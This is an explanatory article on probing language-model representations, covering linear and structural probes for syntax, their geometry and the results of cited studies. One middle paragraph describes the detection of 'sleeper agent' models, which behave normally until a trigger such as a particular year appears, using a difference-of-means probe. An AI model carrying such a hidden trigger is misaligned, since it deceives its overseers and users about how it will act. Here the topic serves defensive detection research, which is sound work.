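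Researchers usually choose linear probes because they want to find information the model can use, and they assume the next layer can easily compute a weighted sum. But Ivanova and colleagues note that most layers of a language model compute non-linear functions, so a linear probe may underestimate what the model can use. They ask researchers to justify the limit they set on a probe's complexity. An alternative is to measure how complex a function must be to extract the feature.

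Intervention, the third goal, goes beyond probing because it means altering the vectors and observing the effect on the model's output. A probe can only suggest where to intervene.

### When every function is allowed

Allowing every function helps with the first goal for a mathematical reason, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) set out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let $T$ be a word's part of speech and $R$ its vector. The information that the vector carries about the tag is

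$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second quantity directly, but no probe's expected cross-entropy, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, can be lower than it. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, which brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated $H(T)$ at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23, so the vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits. For static vectors, the cross-entropy was 0.39, which gives an estimate of 3.22 bits. If the BERT probe had been poor, with a cross-entropy of 0.60, the estimate would have been 3.01 bits, and BERT would have looked worse than the static vectors. To avoid this,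 Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best.

Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT's vectors beat static vectors in only five of the eleven languages they studied. A BERT vector cannot actually contain less information than the word's static vector, because it identifies the word and so carries everything the static vector does. The researchers attribute the apparent deficits to limited training data.

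Taken to its limit, the same argument makes probing pointless for the last goal. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle some function recovers the sentence from its vectors. An unrestricted family of probes includes that function followed by a perfect parser. This probe would score perfectly because an English sentence largely determines its own grammar. An untrained network would get the same score if it also gave different sentences different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that a perfect probe gives insight into the language but not into the representations.

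Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Signals in the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. Alain and Bengio illustrate the problem with a photograph of a lion and the same picture as pages of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the photograph.

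Suppose one model places two nouns at 1 and 2 on a line and two verbs at 3 and 4, so a single cut at 2.5 separates them. A second model places the nouns at 1 and 3 and the verbs at 2 and 4, where the best single cut classifies only three of the four words correctly. An unrestricted family of probes scores 100% on both models, so researchers can't tell from the score which model keeps its nouns together. They can tell if they allow only a single cut, because the first model then scores 100% and the second 75%.

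The advice to use the best probe available and the advice to use a simple one serve different goals, so they do not really conflict. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal how a model structures its information, and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

### Does intent separate a probe from a parser?

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, say that the main difference between a syntactic probe and a parser is the researcher's intent. Researchers build a parser to beat the best existing one, but they build a probe to show what the vectors contain, so they usually give it few parameters. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had made the same point a year earlier and concluded that the only reason to design a probe differently from a parser is to keep it simple.

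A reviewer of the earlier paper objected that using a parser's error measure builds the idea of a tree into the training, so it can no longer show whether the trees arose in the model by themselves. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, merely converted into distances. They are right that annotators supply the trees in both cases, but the two error measures support different claims. Only a low error on all the distances is evidence that the space reproduces the whole tree to scale.

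Intent is a weak criterion for distinguishing analysis from training. If one person runs a script to build a parser and another runs the same script to study BERT, both get the same weights and the same accuracy. The second person's purpose doesn't make that accuracy better evidence. The two people differ in what they then claim, and therefore in which other explanations they have to rule out.

A parser only has to work on sentences that people actually write, so it can benefit from linking *dog* and *barked* partly because dogs bark. But someone who claims that BERT encodes syntax has to show that the probe is not relying on meaning. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took sentences from a treebank and replaced many of the words with invented ones of the same grammatical type, which left the trees unchanged. For a probe with a parser's error measure, the share of correct links fell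 by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models. BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of static vectors combined with word positions.

A company selling a parser could ignore the drop on nonsense sentences, since its customers parse ordinary ones. But for the claim about BERT, the drop means that part of the original score was not evidence of syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the drop may come from the probes, which were trained only on ordinary sentences.

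Conversely, researchers sometimes leave a model frozen but have a practical aim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the input. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged a model's vectors for a few prompts in which it answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no". When they scored new inputs along the resulting direction, a triggered input scored higher than an untriggered one in over 99% of random pairs.

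The main test of a detector is whether it works on new inputs, including new kinds of trigger. Barez and colleagues consider detection a proper use of probing, but would require a causal test before anyone claimed that the model uses the direction. The result is also weak evidence about geometry. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the two groups of vectors lie so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

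## What the choice of functions reveals about geometry

Choosing a family of functions for a probe means making a hypothesis about how the model lays out the feature, so each family has its own geometric meaning. Ivanova and colleagues add that a probe's success is more interesting when its function is simpler, because a highly non-linear network doesn't have to arrange features in a simple way. Four families are common.

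| Family | Formula | Hypothesis about the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | $\theta^\top h$, where $\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ | The two classes lie apart along the line between their averages |
| Linear classifier | $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ | Flat boundaries separate the classes |
| Rank-limited map | $g(Bh)$, where $B$ has $d$ rows | A subspace of $d$ dimensions carries the feature |
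| Multilayer perceptron | $\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h))$ | Some boundary, possibly a bent one, separates the classes |

The first family, which MacDiarmid and colleagues used to detect sleeper agents, needs almost no fitting. The researcher classifies a new (centred) vector by the sign of its dot product with the difference between the two class averages. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, did this for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, using the last layer's vector for the final punctuation mark. They took the direction from example sentences in the linguistics literature and tested it on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. A probe passed a set if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe with shuffled labels, and by at least 5%. The share of sets passed ranged from 13.4% for the smallest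 model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. When they took the direction from one BLiMP set and tested it on another, about 56% of the pairings passed, averaged over models. The vectors of sentences with quite different errors therefore seem to be displaced in partly the same direction.

A linear classifier can learn any direction for each class. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of points where their scores are equal, $(w_i - w_j)^\top h + (b_i - b_j) = 0$, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A class's region therefore cannot have dents or holes. If the probe classifies two vectors as verbs, it also classifies the point halfway between them as a verb. If a model placed its verbs in a ring around its nouns in two dimensions, no linear classifier on those dimensions could separate them.

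In a rank-limited map, the matrix $B$ reduces each vector to $d$ numbers, which are the only input to the function $g$. The decision boundaries are flat if $g$ is linear and can bend if $g$ is more flexible, but only within the subspace that $B$ preserves.

A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network. Its ReLU step replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the boundary fold. With enough folds, the boundary can approximate almost any curve. Li and Subramani used 64 hidden units. A high score from such a probe shows that a boundary exists but reveals little about its shape, and a large network may also have memorised its training words.

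### What a linear probe cannot detect

Suppose a researcher replaces every vector $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix can undo it. For any old weights $w$, the new weights $A^{-\top}w$ give

$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top (Ah) = w^\top A^{-1}A h = w^\top h$$

If an invertible matrix $A$ is applied to every vector, a linear probe $BA^{-1}$ on the new vectors makes the same predictions as $B$ did on the old ones. The best score therefore cannot change, even though $A$ may change nearly every length and angle in the space. The same holds for rank-limited maps, because $BA^{-1}$ has the same rank as $B$, and for a multilayer perceptron, because $W_1A^{-1}$ is just another first matrix.

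The four animal words from the first section show the effect. Here $A$ adds each word's second coordinate to its first.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 4) | (5, 4) |
| dogs | (3, 4) | (7, 4) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| cats | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |

Before the change, *dog* is closer to *cat* (a distance of 3) than to *cats* (about 3.6). Afterwards, it is closer to *cats* (3.2) than to *cat* (4.2). A linear probe for grammatical number classifies all four words correctly both times, but its test changes from whether the first coordinate is above 2 to whether the first coordinate minus the second is above 2.

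The difference of class means no longer separates the classes after this change. The averages are now (3.5, 2.5) and (5.5, 2.5), so the method puts the boundary at a first coordinate of 4.5 and misclassifies *dog* and *cats*. In general, its direction $\theta$ becomes $A\theta$ and its score becomes $\theta^\top A^\top A h$, which ranks all vectors as before only in special cases, such as when $A$ is a rotation. A success like Li and Kim's is therefore stronger evidence about the raw arrangement of the vectors than a trained linear classifier's success would be, and a failure is weaker evidence about whether the feature is linearly readable.

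A good linear probe shows that some linear transformation of the space encodes the feature, but not that the original distances or angles do. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a linear change of coordinates alters cosine similarity but not the lowest loss a linear probe can reach.

Although a frozen model has only one set of vectors, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that their coordinates are partly arbitrary. If a matrix $\Lambda$ turns the last layer's vectors $h$ into output scores, then for any invertible matrix $A$, a model with vectors $Ah$ and matrix $\Lambda A^{-1}$ has identical outputs. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions, any two models whose outputs always agree have last-layer vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. If such a map can turn a probe in a family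 into one outside it, that family might find a feature in one model and miss it in another with the same outputs.

Lee and Kondor also show that, among finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree are preserved by every such map. Linear probes are the case of degree 1. A change of basis preserves a probe's low rank but not its reliance on a few coordinates. When they applied random maps to synthetic data, a probe that kept its 50 chosen terms fell to an $R^2$ of −18.3, while a full quadratic probe, converted by formula, reproduced its old scores almost exactly. The proof about equivalent models covers only the last layer, and they leave open which symmetries hold in the middle layers.

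### How penalties and small samples break the invariance

The argument is about the best function in an unrestricted family, but ridge regression penalises large weights, and $A^{-\top}w$ can be much larger than $w$. Suppose there are four training words, and one coordinate and the label are both +1 for plural words and −1 for singular ones. With the penalty of 0.01 that Li and Subramani used, the predictions are about ±0.998. If the coordinate is a hundred times smaller, the predictions shrink to about ±0.04, although the coordinate still distinguishes plural from singular perfectly. With 10,000 training words, the same small coordinate would give predictions of about ±0.99, so the problem shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

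Even without a penalty, a probe trained on few examples can depend on the scale of the coordinates. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, many sets of weights typically fit the examples perfectly but give different predictions for new words. Software often picks the smallest set, and rescaling the coordinates can change which set is smallest. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent tends to fit directions with large variance first. So in practice, probes somewhat favour features that account for much of the vectors' variation.

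But networks on which a linear probe scores perfectly can still differ greatly in their geometry. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained small networks to recover two hidden numbers from a scrambled input, with and without a penalty on the weights. A linear readout recovered the numbers perfectly both times. They then predicted the networks' vectors from the two numbers, which explained 99% of the variance with the penalty and 78% without it. In an untrained network of the same width, the numbers explained only about 20%, yet a linear readout still recovered them almost perfectly. These results come from a simulation, and the paper's real models process images, but the algebra is the same for words.

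### How many dimensions a feature needs

An invertible map preserves the number of dimensions a feature needs, though it can change distances. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured this number in ELMo and the smaller BERT. For each $d$, they trained a matrix that reduces a vector to $d$ numbers and a multilayer perceptron that predicts the feature from them. They tried every $d$ up to 32, then kept doubling it, to find the smallest $d$ whose held-out accuracy was within five points of the best. Because the perceptron is flexible, they could measure the number of dimensions separately from the shape of the boundaries between feature values.

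The three tasks, all on the Penn Treebank, were to predict a word's part of speech, the grammatical relation between a word and its head, and which word the head is. In the control task for part of speech, each word gets an arbitrary tag. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the number of dimensions for BERT.

| Layer | Part of speech | Relation | Head | Arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
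| 0 | 81 / 4 | 83 / 6 | 60 / 13 | 77 / 26 |
| 1 | 84 / 5 | 88 / 6 | 71 / 17 | 80 / 128 |
| 4 | 88 / 6 | 90 / 5 | 77 / 13 | 80 / 128 |
| 8 | 88 / 7 | 90 / 5 | 81 / 13 | 75 / 256 |
| 12 | 85 / 10 | 88 / 6 | 76 / 20 | 68 / 256 |

Across both models, part of speech needed 4 to 10 dimensions, the relation 3 to 6 and the head 11 to 21. Arbitrary tags needed far more, so the small numbers are not simply a property of the space. The control task for heads is an exception at 7 to 23 dimensions, which Hernandez and Andreas attribute to the task being too easy. Training also matters, since part of speech needed 14 dimensions in layer 1 of an untrained BERT and only 5 in the trained one. I don't think the table shows that four dimensions separate all 45 tags, because a probe can get many of the rare ones wrong and still fall within the five-point tolerance.

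Hernandez and Andreas then replaced the multilayer perceptron with a linear classifier on the same few dimensions. Accuracy stayed within a point in every layer for part of speech but fell by 2 to 10 points for heads. They describe the encodings as low-dimensional but non-linear, which fits the results for heads better than those for part of speech.

Some of the subspaces are nested. Hernandez and Andreas searched within the full part-of-speech subspace for a smaller one that distinguishes the kinds of noun, and within that for one that handles proper nouns. They did the same for verbs and present-tense verbs. Where they found nesting, the noun and verb subspaces had roughly half as many dimensions as the full one. They found no smaller noun subspace in layers 0, 1 and 4 of BERT.

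A feature that takes up few dimensions can still be spread across many neurons, the individual coordinates of a vector. Hernandez and Andreas set BERT's 768 coordinates to zero one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt the probe least. For part of speech, they could remove about a third before accuracy dropped much, but for relations, accuracy began to drop immediately. A smaller set of neurons may be enough, because the search was greedy and they did not refit the probe along the way.

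Finally, they removed subspaces from BERT's last layer and checked its predictions. In *The author that the senators hurt is okay*, they hid either *author* or *is* and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms. Removing the three dimensions that distinguish verb forms weakened BERT's preference for the correct verb but hardly affected its choice of noun. Removing the four noun dimensions did the reverse. Removing the verb dimensions lowered the total probability of verbs in the verb's position only from 0.54 to 0.50. These results are good evidence that the output step depends on these dimensions, but they don't show how earlier layers use them.

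The effect of removing a direction also depends on angles, unlike the probe's score. In the original animal example, deleting the number direction puts *dog* and *dogs* on the same point. In the altered version, deleting the probe's direction by orthogonal projection leaves them at (4.5, 4.5) and (5.5, 5.5), so some information about number remains. Another method, INLP, repeats the removal until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class. It was more destructive here, reducing the probability of verbs to 0.38.

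### How linear are relations between words?

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested 40 relations between pairs of words. They join the two words' vectors into one long vector $[e_1; e_2]$ and call a relation linear if some matrix $M$ satisfies

$$M[e_1; e_2] = 0 \quad \text{exactly when the two words are related}$$

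To measure how closely this holds, they minimise the average squared length of $M[e_1; e_2]$ over related pairs, while keeping the squared length at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. A minimum of zero means it holds exactly.

| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word formation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts, such as country and language | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
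| Word meaning, such as part and whole | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that these models encode inflection and word formation almost perfectly linearly, but the zeros are weak evidence for this. The joined GloVe vector for a word pair has 600 numbers, and each of these relations has only about 100 to 200 related pairs. At least 400 directions are therefore at right angles to every related pair, and a matrix built from those directions gives zero for all the pairs. Random vectors would almost certainly pass the same test, and the study has no random baseline or held-out pairs.

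Some of the high errors are just as unavoidable. Suppose the data link *banana* with *yellow* and *green*, and *grass* with *green* only. Then

$$[\text{grass};\text{yellow}] = [\text{grass};\text{green}] + [\text{banana};\text{yellow}] - [\text{banana};\text{green}]$$

If $M$ gives zero for the three related pairs, it must also give zero for *grass* and *yellow*, whatever the vectors are. Relations in which words share several partners therefore look non-linear in any model.

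Testing a probe on held-out words is a better test. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* fitted linear classifiers to vectors for short prompts containing two words, with no word shared between training and test. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 98% for antonyms, 84% for pairs like *dog* and *beagle*, 75% for pairs like *dog* and *animal*, and 74% for synonyms. Guessing among the five classes would give about 20%, so linear functions recover a good deal about these relations. Without a non-linear probe for comparison, it is unclear whether synonyms scored lower because of a curved layout or because the vectors carry less information about them.

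### Building a probe from fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from a hypothesis about the whole vector. A sentence such as *the actor will see the chef* has three *roles* (subject, verb and object), and each role has a *filler*, the word in that position. Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. The outer product $f r^\top$, a table of all products of their coordinates, binds the two together, and the sentence is the sum of these tables:

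$$E = f_{\text{actor}}\, r_{\text{subject}}^\top + f_{\text{see}}\, r_{\text{verb}}^\top + f_{\text{chef}}\, r_{\text{object}}^\top$$

The model's vector is then approximately $h = W\,\text{vec}(E) + b$, where vec lists the table's entries in one column. To find the subject, take a vector $u$ whose product with the subject role is 1 and with the other roles 0. Then $Eu = f_{\text{actor}}$. Undoing $W$, multiplying by $u$ and comparing the result with every filler vector are all linear steps, so together they form a linear probe:

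$$W_{\text{probe}} = F\,(u^\top \otimes I)\,W^{+}, \qquad b_{\text{probe}} = -W_{\text{probe}}\,b$$

Here $F$ stacks the filler vectors, $W^{+}$ approximately reverses $W$, and $u^\top \otimes I$ applies $u$ to the flattened table. Zhang and McCoy learned the fillers, roles and $W$ from 23,717 sentences that all follow this pattern, using 77 occupations and five verbs. They compared the constructed probes with ordinary trained probes on new sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

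| Model | Probe | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | trained | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | constructed | 99.7 | 100 | 98.3 |
| ModernBERT | trained | 99.3 | 100 | 96.5 |
| ModernBERT | constructed | 89.6 | 98.0 | 91.5 |

The constructed probes still depend on labels, because Zhang and McCoy supplied each sentence's words and roles when they fitted the encoding. Ordinary subject and object probes have separate weights, but the constructed ones are linked by a shared vector for *actor*, which lowers performance by less than two points for Qwen3-8B. The evidence is limited to one rigid sentence pattern, and the encoding accounts for only about 71% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's vectors.

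### Arguments for and against linear probes

The assumption that later parts of a network can easily compute a weighted sum is almost literally true at the last layer, where the model computes its output scores as weighted sums. A linear probe is also easy to interpret, because researchers can compare its direction across layers or remove it, as Hernandez and Andreas did. A more flexible probe may add little. Li and Subramani's multilayer perceptrons predicted lexemes slightly better than linear probes, but their advantage was even larger on random labels.

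Most other layers are non-linear, though, and can use information that a linear probe misses. Zhang and McCoy trained a small recurrent network, a GRU, to reverse sequences of six tokens, which it did perfectly. A linear probe on its internal state identified the last token every time but the first token only 58.7% of the time. The state must contain the first token, because the network has nothing else to reproduce it from. Some of the probe's errors may be due to its training, which lasted only five passes through the data.

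A feature can also be a non-linear combination of linear features, as with subject-verb agreement. Let $a$ be the number of the subject and $b$ the number of the verb, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The product $ab$ is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree. A linear score $pa + qb + c$ can't be positive for both agreeing combinations and negative for both disagreeing ones, because its values add up to $2c$ over each pair.

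Lee and Kondor tested this with Pythia models. They fitted 30 linear probes to individual words, then combined the scores for a subject and a verb to predict whether they agreed. In the 410-million-parameter model, a weighted sum of the scores ranked an agreeing pair above a disagreeing one 75.5% of the time, and a product of two weighted sums did so 95.5% of the time. A general quadratic function can express such products, but it overfitted and reached only 87.2%. The experiment shows that a linear probe can fail on a relation even when the features the relation depends on are easy to read linearly. It does not show that Pythia stores agreement in a curved form, because the subjects and verbs came from different sentences.

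When a linear probe fails, it therefore makes sense to try a slightly larger family of functions with a definite form before turning to a multilayer perceptron. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite several non-linear probes for syntax. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is already a polynomial of degree 2 rather than a weighted sum, because it applies a linear map and then squares distances.

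## Syntax trees as distances: the structural probe

Before 2019, probes for syntax mostly tested one piece of a tree, such as its maximum depth or the label of a link when the researcher supplied the two linked words. Hewitt and Manning wanted to know whether a model's vectors contain the whole tree. Their structural probe tests whether a single linear map can transform the word vectors of every sentence so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them in the dependency tree.

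### The distance probe and the depth probe

The map is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and one column for each number in the model's vectors. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_B(i,j) = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

To compute it, subtract one vector from the other, multiply by $B$, and add up the squares of the $k$ resulting numbers. For example, an imaginary model might give *Dogs chase cats* these vectors:

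| Word | Vector | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| chase | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Dogs | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cats | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1) |

The map here halves the first two coordinates and drops the third. Before the map is applied, the squared distance is 8 between *Dogs* and *cats* and 20 between each noun and *chase*, so the nouns are the closest pair. Afterward, the squared distance is 1 between each noun and the verb and 2 between the two nouns, which matches their distances in the tree.

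To find $B$, Hewitt and Manning use gradient descent on

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_{T_\ell}(i,j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \Big|$$

where $|s_\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$ and $d_{T_\ell}$ counts links in its tree. In their main experiments $B$ is square, which for the larger BERT means 1,048,576 weights, about 23 times as many as in a linear part-of-speech probe on vectors of the same size.

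The data do not determine $B$ completely, since rotating its output leaves every distance the same. As with a linear probe, $B$ can also undo any invertible linear change to the model's vectors. A good score therefore shows that tree distances fit the space after some linear transformation, but the distances between the model's original vectors may be very different from tree distances.

The depth probe uses a second matrix, $B$, fitted so that $\|Bh_i\|^2$ matches the number of links between word $i$ and the root. In the example above, one map would work for both probes because it maps the root to zero. In general, distances don't determine depths, because adding the same vector to every word vector in a sentence changes the vectors' lengths but not the distances between them. Researchers therefore need the depth probe to tell which of two linked words is the head.

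### From distances to a score

The minimum spanning tree turns predicted distances into links. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from the closest to the furthest and link each pair unless the link would close a loop. Suppose the probe makes these predictions for *The dog chased two cats*, with every other pair above 2:

| Pair | Predicted distance | True link? |
|---|---|---|
| two, cats | 0.8 | yes |
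| The, dog | 0.9 | yes |
| dog, chased | 1.2 | yes |
| chased, two | 1.4 | no |
| chased, cats | 1.6 | yes |

The first four links connect all five words, so the procedure never adds the link between *chased* and *cats*. The tree contains three of the four true links, so its UUAS (the share of true links recovered) is 75%. Hewitt and Manning leave punctuation out of this count. They also report a rank correlation between true and predicted distances, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

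They tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. The top half of the table holds the baselines.

| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, input layer | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| ELMo input, averaged with neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| ELMo input, untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
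| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain gets almost half the links right without any model, because many English words attach to a neighbour. A recurrent layer with random weights scores 59.8%, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. The larger BERT recovers a little over half of the links that the random-weight baseline misses. This is strong evidence that training put syntactic information into the vectors, but the effect is smaller than a reader might infer from the 82.5% score alone.

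The best layer depends on the measure, even within one model. In the larger BERT, the probe finds more links at layer 15 but does better on both correlations at layer 16.

Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of rows in $B$ and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 rows for all three models. Sixty-four has since become a common choice. Chen and Chin use it for much larger models, as does *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance and similarity-aware entropy*.

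### Why the distances are squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because it worked better, but they did not explain why. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical reason by showing that ordinary distances cannot reproduce most trees.

If a head has three dependents, each dependent is one link from the head and two links from the other dependents. For ordinary distance to match these link counts, the first and second dependents would have to be 2 apart, with the head at distance 1 from both, so the head would lie exactly halfway between them. The head would also have to lie halfway between the first and third dependents. This would put the second and third dependents at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Ordinary distance can therefore reproduce only trees that are chains, regardless of the number of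 dimensions.

Squared distances avoid this problem. If the head is at (0, 0, 0) and the dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance is 1 between each dependent and the head, and 1 + 1 = 2 between any two dependents. The same construction works for every tree if each link has its own axis, the root is at zero, and every other word is one unit from its head along the axis of their link. A path of $m$ links then has $m$ unit steps at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is $m$. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding.

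They also prove that no power below 2 works for all trees. For example, if the distance to the power 1.5 had to equal the number of links, a head with five dependents could not be laid out, because five points on a sphere around the head cannot all be far enough apart. Powers above 2 always work, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple way to describe the resulting layout.

A sentence of $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions for an exact Pythagorean embedding, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. This may be part of the reason probes on ELMo and both sizes of BERT stopped improving at about the same rank, which puzzled Hewitt and Manning. The limit would then come from the length of English sentences and would be weak evidence about the models. Hernandez and Andreas could find a word's head in 11 to 21 dimensions, but their probe didn't have to keep every pair of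 words at the right distance.

A model would not have to reserve an axis for each link in advance. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so placing each word a random step of length 1 from its head gives nearly the same layout. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between two words four links apart would average 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

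Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to the larger BERT model's vectors and measured the distances between linked words. The average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, whereas an exact match to the tree would make it 1. Prepositions were also closer than expected to words they relate to but aren't directly linked to. These departures are too regular to be noise, and Coenen and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of BERT's vectors includes quantitative information that the treebank's trees lack.

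### The same matrix with a parser's error

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe with a parser that uses the same matrix but only has to sort pairs of words into "near" and "far". The parser's correlations with the true distances were especially poor in Japanese and Arabic, perhaps because those treebanks have longer sentences, in which most pairs are far apart.

In English, the parser scores 11.1 points higher than the structural probe, so the probe's UUAS underestimates how many links a linear map can recover. These scores can't be compared with Hewitt and Manning's, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the last layer of multilingual BERT, a different treebank and at most 12,000 sentences per language.

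### Kernels and curved space

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked why a model should encode syntax linearly at all. They replaced the structural probe's distance with distances from *kernels*, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if the vectors had first passed through some non-linear map. Their most successful kernel, the radial basis function or RBF, gives

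$$d(i,j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The matrix $B$ has the same size as before, so the probe has no extra weights. On multilingual BERT, it changed the scores as follows.

| | Basque | English | Finnish | Korean | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUAS, linear | 58.4 | 58.0 | 59.9 | 68.6 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| UUAS, RBF | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 61.7 |
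| Correlation, linear | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Correlation, RBF | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The UUAS gains do not support White and colleagues' conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. For a given $B$, the RBF distance increases with the ordinary squared distance, so both rank all pairs of words in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe with the same $B$ would build the same trees as the RBF probe.

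The gain must therefore come from training, which finds a different $B$. The RBF formula never exceeds 2, so it cannot match a tree distance of 5 or 10. At best, it can put linked words at the right distance and push all other pairs towards 2, which is close to the parser's "near" and "far". White and colleagues attribute the kernel's weaker correlations to the little weight it gives distant pairs. Unlike the RBF kernel, the other two kernels they tried can reorder pairs, but neither helped consistently. The polynomial kernel raised UUAS in English and Tamil and lowered it in the other four languages, and the sigmoid kernel lowered it in all six.

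White and colleagues also note that the RBF formula resembles the one BERT uses to compute attention, if all the transformed vectors have length 1. They speculate that this resemblance explains the result, because attention could use the same layout to find syntactically close words. But the scores aren't evidence for this explanation if a different training error can account for them.

Using hyperbolic space is a more substantial change. The volume of a ball grows as a power of its radius in ordinary space but exponentially in hyperbolic space, much as the number of words in a fully branching tree grows with depth. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which steps of equal Euclidean length have greater hyperbolic length nearer the rim. In a ball of radius 1, a step from the centre to 0.5 has a hyperbolic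 length of 1.10, while a step from 0.4 to 0.9 along the same radius has a length of 2.10. Hyperbolic distance can rank pairs of points in a different order from any single Euclidean distance.

Their probe maps each vector to 64 numbers, moves the result into the ball and applies a second matrix there. For the larger BERT, the probe has 69,632 weights, while Hewitt and Manning's square matrix has more than a million. The table gives UUAS in per cent.

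| Vectors | Euclidean | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, input layer | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Word position only | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

Chen and colleagues argue that a good probe detects syntax where it exists and nowhere else. The Poincaré probe fits that description better than the Euclidean one, at least against these two baselines. They did not include the untrained recurrent layer, the hardest baseline to beat in 2019, so the Poincaré probe might score higher there too.

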